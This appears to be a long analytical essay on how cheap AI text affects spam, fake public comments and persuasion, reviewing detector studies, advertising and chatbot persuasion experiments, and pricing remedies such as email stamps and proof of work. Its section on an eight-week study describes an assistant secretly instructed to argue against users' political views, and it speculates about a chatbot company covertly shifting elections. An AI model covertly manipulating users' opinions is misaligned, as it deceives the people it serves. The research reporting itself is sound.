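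In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million comments, about 70 percent of them from two operations that didn't need generative AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023) describes a New York Attorney General investigation, which found that broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced over 8.5 million of the comments. Contractors submitted many of these under the names and addresses of real people who did not know about it. A computer science student who opposed the repeal used software to submit over 7 million comments under made-up names.

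The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in 2023 that regulators discovered the fake comments for repeal only because hundreds of thousands of them were uncannily similar. A language model removes that clue by wording each comment differently. At Luna's prices, the student could have generated 7 million different 100-word comments for about $470.

In 2025, Southern California's air quality agency considered phasing out gas-powered appliances. It received tens of thousands of emails, mostly hostile, and its board rejected the plan. Public records and agency staff confirmed that an AI-powered advocacy platform generated more than 20,000 of the comments opposing the plan, according to *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the people whose names were on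 the emails. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent anything.

Three denials are alarming but prove little about the other 20,000, because people whose names had been misused may have been more or less likely to answer than others. The agency did not conclude that AI wrote the comments, and the records do not show that the emails changed the board's vote. The denials also concern consent rather than authorship. A resident who asks a website to draft her objection, then reads and sends it, has taken part in the process, unlike someone whose name a stranger used without permission.

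The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used a commercial detector and found very few AI-written comments in two recent FCC proceedings. The post states that it was itself written by an AI model. One of the dockets held only 61 comments. Technical proceedings of that size mostly interest companies and their lawyers, so they are unlikely to attract large numbers of AI-written comments. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give each agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

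### Does cheaper AI favour bad content?

Cheaper writing could help careful authors as much as careless ones. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, by Zhang Yukun and Zhang Tianyang, gives a reason to think it will not. In their model, producers combine AI with skilled human labour. AI can replace the labour in low-quality content, but in high-quality content it mostly makes the labour more productive. The amount of content a producer makes is

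Q = A[δK^ρ + (1 − δ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is the amount of AI, L the amount of labour, A the producer's productivity and δ the weight on AI. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily producers swap one input for the other when prices change. If σ is above 1, they move so far towards a cheaper input that it takes a larger share of their spending. If σ is below 1, they still need plenty of the other input, and the cheaper one takes a smaller share. The model assumes that σ is above 1 for low-quality content and below 1 for high-quality content. Its simulations use 1.5 and 0.75.

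Those numbers strongly affect how much AI lowers the cost of each kind of content. The simulations start with AI at a price of 1 and labour at 8. If both inputs have equal weight, AI accounts for 74 percent of the cost of low-quality content and 37 percent of the cost of high-quality content. A tenfold fall in the price of AI then cuts the cost of low-quality content by 85 percent and that of high-quality content by 51 percent. If AI became free, low-quality content would cost nothing to make, but high-quality content would still cost 15 percent of the original amount because people would have to do some of the work.

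The model then adds a platform and its readers. The platform decides how strictly to moderate and how much to promote each kind of content, with the aim of earning advertising income. Producers make whatever is profitable under those rules. Readers see an unreliable signal of quality and decide whether checking is worth the effort. When AI gets cheaper, low-quality content becomes more profitable and more plentiful, which makes the signals less reliable for everyone. In the simulation, low-quality content took 57 percent of attention when AI cost 1.4 and 95 percent when it cost 0.6. The price of AI was only weakly correlated with overall welfare (0.167), so the simulation supports the claim that cheaper AI brings more low-quality content better than the claim that it leaves people worse off.

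Neither result is evidence about the real world, because the simulation assumes both the difference between the two kinds of content and the values of σ rather than estimating them from data. The model also defines low-quality content as harmful and possibly false, which excludes the accurate but unwanted material that made up much of the junk mail problem.

By late 2026 the assumption about high-quality work looked wrong in some fields. The best models could write mathematical proofs and working software to a professional standard with little human help, and computers could check much of the result. In those fields AI replaces skilled labour in good work as well as bad. The assumption fits much better where quality depends on first-hand observation. A model can write a review of a washing machine in seconds, but a useful review still requires someone to run the machine. Checking also remains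 expensive in work that has no clear right answer. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article argued, probably correctly, that the cost of such work includes retries, verification and human sign-off, and that this cost will fall much more slowly than the price of a test answer.

A page from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80 times as much as a page from Luna, but the difference is less than 3 cents, or under 3% of the revenue from a page that earns a dollar. The price of a better model therefore no longer explains why anyone publishes junk. More likely reasons are that nobody wants to pay for checking and that the ranking system doesn't reward checking.

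### How much content AI writes

Most estimates of AI's share come from detectors, programs that classify text as human-written or AI-generated based on its wording. They make mistakes, and the companies that publish the figures often sell the detectors. A rising share also doesn't show that volume has grown. If spammers used AI to write every message but sent the same number as today, AI's share of spam would reach 100 percent with no increase in the amount of spam.

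The most careful of these estimates comes from Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), whose *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught. They could not know which emails AI had written, but almost nobody was using a language model for this before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They therefore ran three detectors on the older emails to see how often each raised a false alarm, and on emails they had generated with AI to see how many it missed. With the most precise detector, they estimated that AI had written at least 51 percent of the spam by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, the figure was 14 percent.

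The university's announcement, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), presented this as 51 percent of all spam. The data cover only emails that one company's systems caught. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) notes that most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so most spam in other languages is missing. The estimate is also well over a year old.

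The spammers used AI to correct their grammar and to produce several versions of the same message, apparently to see which got past defences and drew more clicks. Their tricks, such as false urgency, changed little. The study's lead author told Wang that attackers were using AI mainly to improve quality, not to change strategy.

AI-generated content has been measured more on LinkedIn than on any other social network. Three AI-detection companies published figures for mid-2026. Pangram's appear in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), GPTZero's in Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), and Originality.ai's in AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026).

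| Company | Posts examined | Share classed as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Posts over 250 words seen by users of its browser extension from 24 April 2026 | just over 40% |
| GPTZero | Posts seen by users of its browser extension in July 2026 | 42% |
| Originality.ai | 5,000 public posts of at least 100 words on nine topics, July 2026 | 81% |

Originality.ai's share was roughly half in late 2024, almost double the others. GPTZero's was about 30 percent in March. Originality.ai's detector may label more texts as AI, or its nine topics may attract more AI writing. The other two companies counted only what their users came across, which may have lowered their figures if LinkedIn's feed shows proportionately fewer AI posts than its members publish. Those users are not typical either, since people who install an AI detector presumably have strong feelings about the subject. Changes over time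 within one company's data are somewhat more trustworthy than the levels.

Long posts raise the measured share of AI writing. Pangram's full collection had just over a million items of more than 50 words from five sites, and it classed 13.8 percent of them as fully AI-written. LinkedIn supplied a third of the items and 62 percent of the AI ones, which implies that about 26 percent of everything scanned there was AI, counting comments and shorter posts. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives GPTZero's estimate for social media as a whole as about 20 percent. On the discussion site Reddit, people wrote 98 percent of the replies that Pangram scanned. Spero found that AI was more common where people write under their real names. People advertise themselves in LinkedIn posts, so the posts may resemble circulars more than conversation.

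Figures for web articles and music are older. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive. It reported in 2025 that AI had written about half of the new articles since late 2024, with little growth after that. The archive may miss sites that block its software, many of them established publishers. The streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34 percent of new music delivered to it. Deezer counts every upload rather than a sample, but its detector can recognise only music from the generators it was built to detect.

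### Whether supply was ever the limit

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and false information were overblown. False stories were already plentiful, and most people saw few of them because they had little interest in them and relied on mainstream sources. The minority who wanted such stories could already find as many as they liked. Additional stories would therefore mostly go unread. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued the same year that writing a false story had always been cheap compared with getting it in front of people, so cheaper writing would not remove the main obstacle.

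After the 2024 elections, Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1 percent of all the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at 78 election deepfakes (realistic AI-made pictures, recordings or videos of people) and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone. The deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. However, fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, and both findings predate the steepest price cuts and much better models.

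Music fits the argument too. AI tracks were a third of Deezer's new deliveries but only about 0.5 percent of its streams, and Deezer judged up to 70 percent of those streams to be fraudulent, with automated accounts playing the tracks to collect royalties. Listeners may not have wanted the music, but they also had less chance to hear it because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Graphite found something similar on the web, where people had written 86 percent of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. Deezer and Google both influence what their users find, so these results support Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution better than the claim about demand.

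LinkedIn is a harder case for them. The extensions counted posts that people encountered, and AI had written about two in five of the long ones. The people posting them already had accounts and contacts, so they could distribute their posts for free. LinkedIn had also given them a "Write with AI" button, although an executive later announced that the site would rank AI posts lower. Still, people may not want the posts they are shown. James Noll, a software engineer who uses a detector on LinkedIn, told Bloomberg that he "definitely won't even open and read" the posts it flags.

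The argument from demand was about audiences that can skip what they don't want, as Noll can, so it doesn't cover agencies, editors and reviewers, who have to deal with whatever people send them. Distribution is no obstacle to reaching an agency either, since the agency provides the address and promises to read the mail.

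## How much mass messages and AI conversations persuade

The influence of a mass message depends on four factors multiplied together:

influence = N × a × e × d

N is the number of people the message reaches, and a is the share of them who pay attention to it. The persuasion effect, e, is the average change in opinion or behaviour that the message causes, measured against similar people who did not receive it. The share of that change that lasts until it matters, such as until polling day, is d. The distinction between a and e goes back to the political scientist John Zaller, who separated receiving a message from accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) complained in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that almost all research on AI persuasion had skipped the first step, whether people receive the message.

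Suppose a campaign posts a leaflet to a million voters. Half of them read it, 1 percent of those readers are won over, and 10 percent of those won over still agree on polling day, so the leaflet gains 500 votes. The campaign then invites the same voters to talk to a chatbot that wins over 13 percent of the people who use it. If 1 percent accept and 15 percent of the effect lasts until polling day, the chatbot gains 195 votes. The chatbot is thirteen times as persuasive as the leaflet but gains fewer votes because only a fiftieth as many people use it as read the leaflet.

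Print, post and email increased N by making each copy cheaper. Broadcasting also increased a, because a commercial interrupts a programme that people have chosen to watch. Telephone selling should raise both a and e, but the caller's wages keep N small. Cheap AI text mostly affects N. An AI that can hold a conversation has roughly the telephone seller's e without the wages. None of these media obviously affects d.

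Persuasion studies measure different parts of this product. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to watch an advertisement or talk to a chatbot and question them immediately afterwards, so a and d are both close to 1 and the result is e alone. In a field experiment with mail, a campaign sends letters to a random part of a list, and researchers later compare everyone who was sent a letter with everyone who wasn't. The first group includes people who threw the letter away, so the result combines a, e and d and is usually much smaller.

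### Television commercials and campaign leaflets

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 American brands of packaged consumer goods. Firms advertise most where they expect to sell most, so simply comparing advertising with sales would be misleading. But firms buy as much as 80 percent of airtime well in advance, and stations often sell it in bundles, so a brand may get more commercials in one city than in another for reasons unrelated to demand that week. After allowing for differences between stores, seasonal patterns and national trends, the researchers compared sales where brands happened to get more advertising with sales where they got less.

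For the median brand, 1 percent more advertising raised sales by 0.014 percent, including purchases in later weeks. At that rate, doubling the advertising would raise sales by about 1 percent. For two-thirds of the brands, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. The mean effect was 0.023 percent. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported averages more than six times as large, possibly because striking results are easier to publish. A set of randomised experiments from the 1980s, which is less affected by that problem, found an effect of 0.05 percent for established products.

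Political advertisements are little more persuasive. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 American presidential campaign. Each week some participants watched one or two current campaign advertisements, while others watched one for car insurance. The 49 political advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

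The average effect can be small even if a few susceptible groups are strongly affected, or if large effects in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers found little evidence of either. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. All these people had just watched the advertisement, so a real broadcast would probably have a smaller effect. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested how advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times affected actual votes, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share.

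Campaign leaflets, the political equivalent of junk mail, have been tested most thoroughly in the field. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reviewed 40 field experiments on letters, telephone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and added nine new ones. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election changed votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points, and the margin of error easily included zero. Their best estimate was that such contact persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate they could justify was one in 175. In the most precise mail experiment, the estimated effect of a mailing was 0.01 percentage points.

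Campaign contact many months before an election often changed people's minds, but the effect had disappeared in the two studies that returned to those voters later. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have heard the arguments from both sides, so a leaflet has no lasting effect. Unrequested mail can persuade people when they have little other information. Ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy, carry no party label, and campaign contact shifted votes on them by an average of 3.2 points. One of the studies they reviewed covered mailings about twelve measures, and ten of the mailings moved votes by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

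### Why senders accept small effects

Advertising with a tiny effect can still be profitable if it is cheap enough. A brand with annual sales of $100 million might keep 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. At the median effect that Shapiro and colleagues found, 1 percent more television advertising brings in $14,000 of extra sales and $4,200 of profit. The increase is profitable only if it costs less than $4,200, so the whole television budget has to be below $420,000, or 0.42 percent of sales.

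More than 80 percent of the 288 brands were overspending on television advertising, losing money at the margin in a typical week. Compared with no television advertising, the full schedule made money for only about a third, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the true share could be larger. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers overestimate what advertising does because they measure it poorly, and that others would rather not find out because proof of waste could hurt their careers.

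This weakens the common inference that a kind of advertising must work because firms keep paying for it. Senders can fill a channel with messages that persuade almost nobody if they believe the messages work. Cheap AI content could make that mistaken belief more common, because firms have little reason to test messages that cost them almost nothing.

Political campaigns have a better reason to accept small effects, because a few votes can decide who wins. Coppock said in a Yale press release, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), that the effects his team found "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election". At 50 cents a letter, each vote gained would cost $400 by Kalla and Broockman's best guess and $87.50 by their most optimistic estimate. A candidate who is a few hundred votes behind might pay either. Sending spam to 800 people costs 8 cents at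 the retail price, so an email could be 5,000 times less persuasive than a letter and still gain votes at the same cost, just as pharmacy spam survived because it cost so little to send.

### What conversation adds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. Others read a 200-word argument written by a model instead. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading its argument, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive than reading its argument.

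In absolute terms, conversation added 2.9 and 3.6 points to the roughly 7 points that the written argument achieved alone. The written argument had about two-thirds of the effect and took perhaps a minute to read, while the average conversation lasted nine minutes. If people's time is the main constraint, conversation is a smaller advance than the percentages suggest. Its effects lasted reasonably well, though, and 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

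These experiments also tested the effect of tailoring messages to each person, an ability that Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard stress in AI propaganda. Giving the models details such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for holding a view added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Personal details may matter more in phishing, where they make a false sender look genuine.

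Using facts increased persuasion more than tailoring did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to offer plenty of facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. They were also less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the instruction to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among replies written by a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o released in 2024, so a sender may be able to build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's permission.

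### AI against debaters, canvassers and advertisements

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared newer models with 56 competitive debaters and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

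| Persuader | Average words per message | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited at random | not given | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | not given | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | not given | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | about 12.9 |

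AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, when the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace of about 55 words per message and a wait of about 92 seconds before each one. Without these limits, the AI replied in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling which persuaders were making things up.

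The tie matters for text messaging because few people will read 294 words at a time from a stranger on their phone. With short messages, the AI's main advantage would be its price. A typical conversation in the study had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes, so at 294 words a message the AI wrote about 1,760 words. At the output prices given earlier, that would cost about 9 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and about a tenth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna, though the study tested neither model. A person paid $15 an hour would cost $3.50 for the same 14 minutes.

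Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new request for money, but the charity had already received the first donations.

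The 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot and a campaign advertisement were about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and found that AI was more persuasive. Conversations with AI raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Conversations raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault stopped the advertisement from playing, so the researchers used an adjusted result from the 2025 study. They also tested a later set of models, but not against an advertisement.

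Even the advertisements were far more persuasive in this study than the presidential ones were in 2016, although people in both studies had to watch them. This is probably because most Americans had a firm view of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, while fewer are likely to have had one about tuition rules. A 20-point shift on a policy question is therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot could shift a presidential vote.

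The chatbots also took more of people's time. They wrote a median of 614 words, which takes two or three minutes to read, and participants had to type replies. Per minute of attention, the advertisement on immigration persuaded more people than the chatbots did.

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 by traditional methods. They added that traditional methods were much easier to expand. A better chatbot lowers the cost per persuaded voter, but it doesn't increase the small number of people who want to discuss politics with one.

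### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an AI can persuade people who don't have to discuss the subject. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to the assistant, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

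For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few people hold fixed opinions on it and because it comes up easily when people discuss jobs and money.

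Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. A shift of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of the range to ahead of about 64 percent of people, and a shift of 0.034 would move them ahead of about 51 percent. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert effort by 1 point, which could be chance.

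The researchers paid participants for at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument about basic income. The researchers then put an economics story into every user's daily news and added suggested topics about money. Even so, 40 percent of the group never encountered basic income, and the assistant raised it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.

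The assistant's argument didn't reach everyone in the covert group, but that explains only part of the tenfold gap. People assigned to that group were 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 on the people it reached, which is twice as large but still less than a fifth of 0.36.

| Whose opinions | Effect in standard deviations | Increase over the row above |
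|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 | |
| Those who heard the covert argument | 0.068 | 2 times |
| The same, among people whose chats offered an opening in the last day before the survey | 0.14 | 2.1 times |
| People who had one open conversation, questioned at once | 0.36 | 2.6 times |

On these figures, the first doubling comes from whether people received the message at all, and the second from how recently they might have received it. The third step probably reflects how much of the message they received. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. In the formula, covert persuasion had a lower a, a lower d and a weaker e, because a passing remark is a weaker message than an argument.

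The third row is less certain than the others because it covers only the 24 percent of respondents who happened to talk about a suitable subject just before the survey, and they may differ from everyone else. Another result suggests that delivering persuasive messages more often would not have increased their effect much. Velez and colleagues used earlier chats to predict which users would give the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no further.

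A side experiment points to length and focus instead. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they told to give some participants a favourable view of the subject. This shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later, so the assistant could persuade people when they had a reason to stay on the subject.

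Users of the covert assistant were also slightly more likely than others to find it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its assistant persuade more aggressively would presumably have a larger effect on opinions and lose more customers.

### Where conversation already happens

This evidence can be read to mean that attention still limits persuasion, as it did for leaflets and commercials. People rarely raise politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent. The people who do raise politics probably follow it closely and are harder to move. Participants in the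 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged seven exchanges when they could have collected their fee after two, so people can find these arguments engaging. But they had already agreed to take part in a paid survey, and the researchers named attention as perhaps the most important bottleneck.

The other reading is that AI can join conversations people are already having, so it will not have to attract them to new ones. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Unlike the covert assistant, a texting campaign does not have to wait for the subject to come up. But its influence depends heavily on how many recipients reply, and a flood of such texts would lower the reply rate, as happens with junk mail.

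AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance, already get plenty of attention from their users. The covert assistant is only weak evidence about them, because using an assistant for four weeks to plan trips and check facts does not create a friendship. Users who trusted the assistant shifted somewhat more than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends can be unusually effective. It is not known whether people would trust a companion in that way if it brought up an election.

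Shopping assistants avoid most of the obstacles. The customer raises the subject, so nearly everyone in the conversation is paying attention. The purchase may follow within minutes, so the effect does not have to last. In the donation experiment, which had the same structure, AI raised about three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers. A fraudster who needs one bank transfer is in the same position as the shop. The second reading is more convincing for sales, donations and scams. The first fits elections better, because the subject seldom comes up, the effect has to last until polling day, and most voters have a party to guide them.

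A company that runs a popular chatbot might still influence an election through its reach. One change to the chatbot's instructions would affect every user at no extra cost, and no opponent could reply inside the same conversation. If 50 million voters used the chatbot, a one-point shift would move 500,000 votes. But the one-point estimate comes from a question about basic income, chosen because opinions on it are easy to move, and its margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch such a company by asking its chatbot the same questions at intervals and checking whether the answers become more political.

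## Charging senders or limiting how much they send

A message that persuades one person in a million is worth sending if it costs almost nothing. The most direct remedy is to charge for each message or limit how many a sender may send. Post offices charged for letters long before anyone worried about junk mail, because letters are expensive to carry.

### Postage and bulk rates

Until 1840 the recipient of a letter in Britain usually paid for it, at an average of about sixpence. The government then moved the charge to the sender and cut it to a penny for an ordinary letter. The Post Office carried about 76 million letters in 1839 and 169 million in 1840. Most of the extra letters were presumably welcome, so the old price had been preventing correspondence that people wanted, and any charge for sending risks doing the same.

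Postage limits advertising less when post offices sell bulk mail at a discount, as they do. The table compares the two main classes of American mail. The 2025 figures come from the annual results of the United States Postal Service, USPS (2025). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Postal Service reports $6.5 billion loss for fiscal 2026* (2026) gives percentage changes for the year that ended on 30 September 2026, and the 2026 rows apply those changes to the 2025 figures.

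| Class and fiscal year | Items (billions) | Revenue ($ billions) | Revenue per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Class Mail, 2025 | 42.0 | 25.8 | 61 cents |
| Marketing Mail, 2025 | 56.8 | 15.7 | 28 cents |
| First-Class Mail, 2026 | 39.9 | 26.1 | 65 cents |
| Marketing Mail, 2026 | 56.1 | 16.6 | 30 cents |

Marketing Mail, which carries most postal advertising, made up 52 percent of everything the Postal Service delivered in 2025 and brought in a fifth of its revenue. Advertisers pay less than half as much per item as the senders of First-Class Mail. They earn part of this discount by sorting the letters by route, printing barcodes on them and often trucking them to a depot near the recipients.

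Small increases in postage don't seem to drive many advertisers away. Revenue per item of Marketing Mail rose by about 6 percent in 2026, while volume fell by only 1.1 percent. From April to June, according to USPS (2026), revenue per item was about 8 percent higher than a year earlier, and volume rose by 4 percent. Candidates in the November midterm elections probably accounted for some of that growth, so the quarter's figures understate how much postage matters to shops and banks.

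The Postal Service needs the advertisers' money. It lost $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026, and its carriers visit 170 million addresses six days a week whether or not they have catalogues to deliver. If Marketing Mail disappeared, the service would lose $16.6 billion in revenue but save only part of its costs. Sanders (2026) reports in *USPS warns of major changes to post offices and mail delivery* that Postmaster General David Steiner threatened to drastically change the number of post offices and the service for marketing mail unless Congress helped.

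The Postal Service sells delivery rather than attention, unlike the profit-seeking channel owner in Anderson and de Palma's model. The Postal Service earns the same 30 cents whether the household reads the letter or throws it away. American law also limits how fast it can raise its prices. Postage has kept junk mail far below the volume of email spam, but the Postal Service, which sets the price, has little reason to reduce junk mail further.

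### The price of a text message

A rough comparison of text messaging in the United States and China links higher prices with less spam. In the historical figures that Rao and Reiley collected, an American text cost around 10 cents and less than 1 percent of messages were spam. In China, where texts were much cheaper, about 30 percent were spam. At 10 cents a text, an advertiser who makes a $50 profit per sale needs one buyer in every 500 recipients to break even, which is hard to achieve when texting strangers.

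This comparison covers only two countries, which also differed in their laws and in how phone companies policed their networks, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the break-even rule. American phone companies based the price on what customers would pay, not on what would stop spam, and a text cost them almost nothing to carry. A teenager who sent 50 texts a day at that price would have owed $1,825 a year. Customers preferred unlimited plans once companies offered them, and those plans removed the per-text charge that had deterred spam.

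### A stamp for email

The same reasoning led many people to propose a charge for email. Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, predicted in January 2004 that spam would be solved within two years, partly by making senders pay. In the simplest scheme, the sender attaches an electronic stamp to each message, and the recipient's mail provider rejects messages without one.

The Storm pharmacy campaign shows how small the stamp could be. It brought in $2,731.88 from about 348 million messages, or 0.0008 cents per message. A stamp of 0.001 cents would have cost the campaign $3,476, more than its revenue. At that rate, someone who sends 40 emails a day would pay about 15 cents a year.

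The more a sender earns per message, the higher the price needed to deter them. Suppose a fraudster takes $5,000 from each victim and finds one victim per 100,000 emails, earning an average of 5 cents per email. The garden supplier from the earlier example makes $50 per sale and would sell to 0.3 percent of people who don't garden, so it would earn an average of 15 cents per email to them.

| Sender | Earnings per email, which the stamp must exceed | Yearly cost of such a stamp to someone sending 40 emails a day |
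|---|---|---|
| Storm pharmacy campaign | 0.0008 cents | 11 cents |
| Fraudster | 5 cents | $730 |
| Garden supplier writing to non-gardeners | 15 cents | $2,190 |

A stamp therefore works best against the least profitable spam. If AI raises response rates, the price needed to stop spam rises in proportion. A fraudster who triples the number of victims by tailoring each email can afford a stamp of almost 15 cents, less the cost of tailoring. The garden supplier is a different problem, because a firm that can earn 15 cents per stranger it contacts sells something that a fair number of strangers want. Pricing it out would protect the other 99.7 percent of recipients at the expense of those buyers.

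Chiao and MacKie-Mason describe a laboratory experiment by Robert Kraut and colleagues in which a price on email, as expected, made senders choose their recipients more carefully and send fewer messages. They add that senders of legitimate mail have to pay too.

Some companies tried a limited version. Daum, then the largest web portal in South Korea, introduced an email stamp in 2003. In early 2006 America Online and Yahoo announced preferential treatment for email from companies that paid between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message. Campaign groups attacked the American scheme as an email tax. They reasonably worried that a provider selling a way past its filter would make more money when the filter treated unpaid mail badly. Goodmail, the company that ran the scheme for both providers, closed in 2011.

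### Paying with computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, a 1992 paper by the cryptographers Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, proposed making senders spend computing time instead of money. Before a message goes out, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that is moderately hard but whose answer is very easy to check. People now call this proof of work.

Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997, is the best-known version for email. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a string of ones and zeros that nobody can predict without running it. The sender's software combines the recipient's address and the date with a number, runs the function, and tries new numbers until the result begins with 20 zeros. Each try has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, so the search takes about a million tries on average, while the recipient's software can check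 the number by running the function once. A spammer can't reuse the number for a second recipient because the result also depends on the address.

If each puzzle takes ten seconds, a person sending 40 emails a day will hardly notice, and one computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day. A spammer who wants to send a hundred million a day would need more than 11,000 computers.

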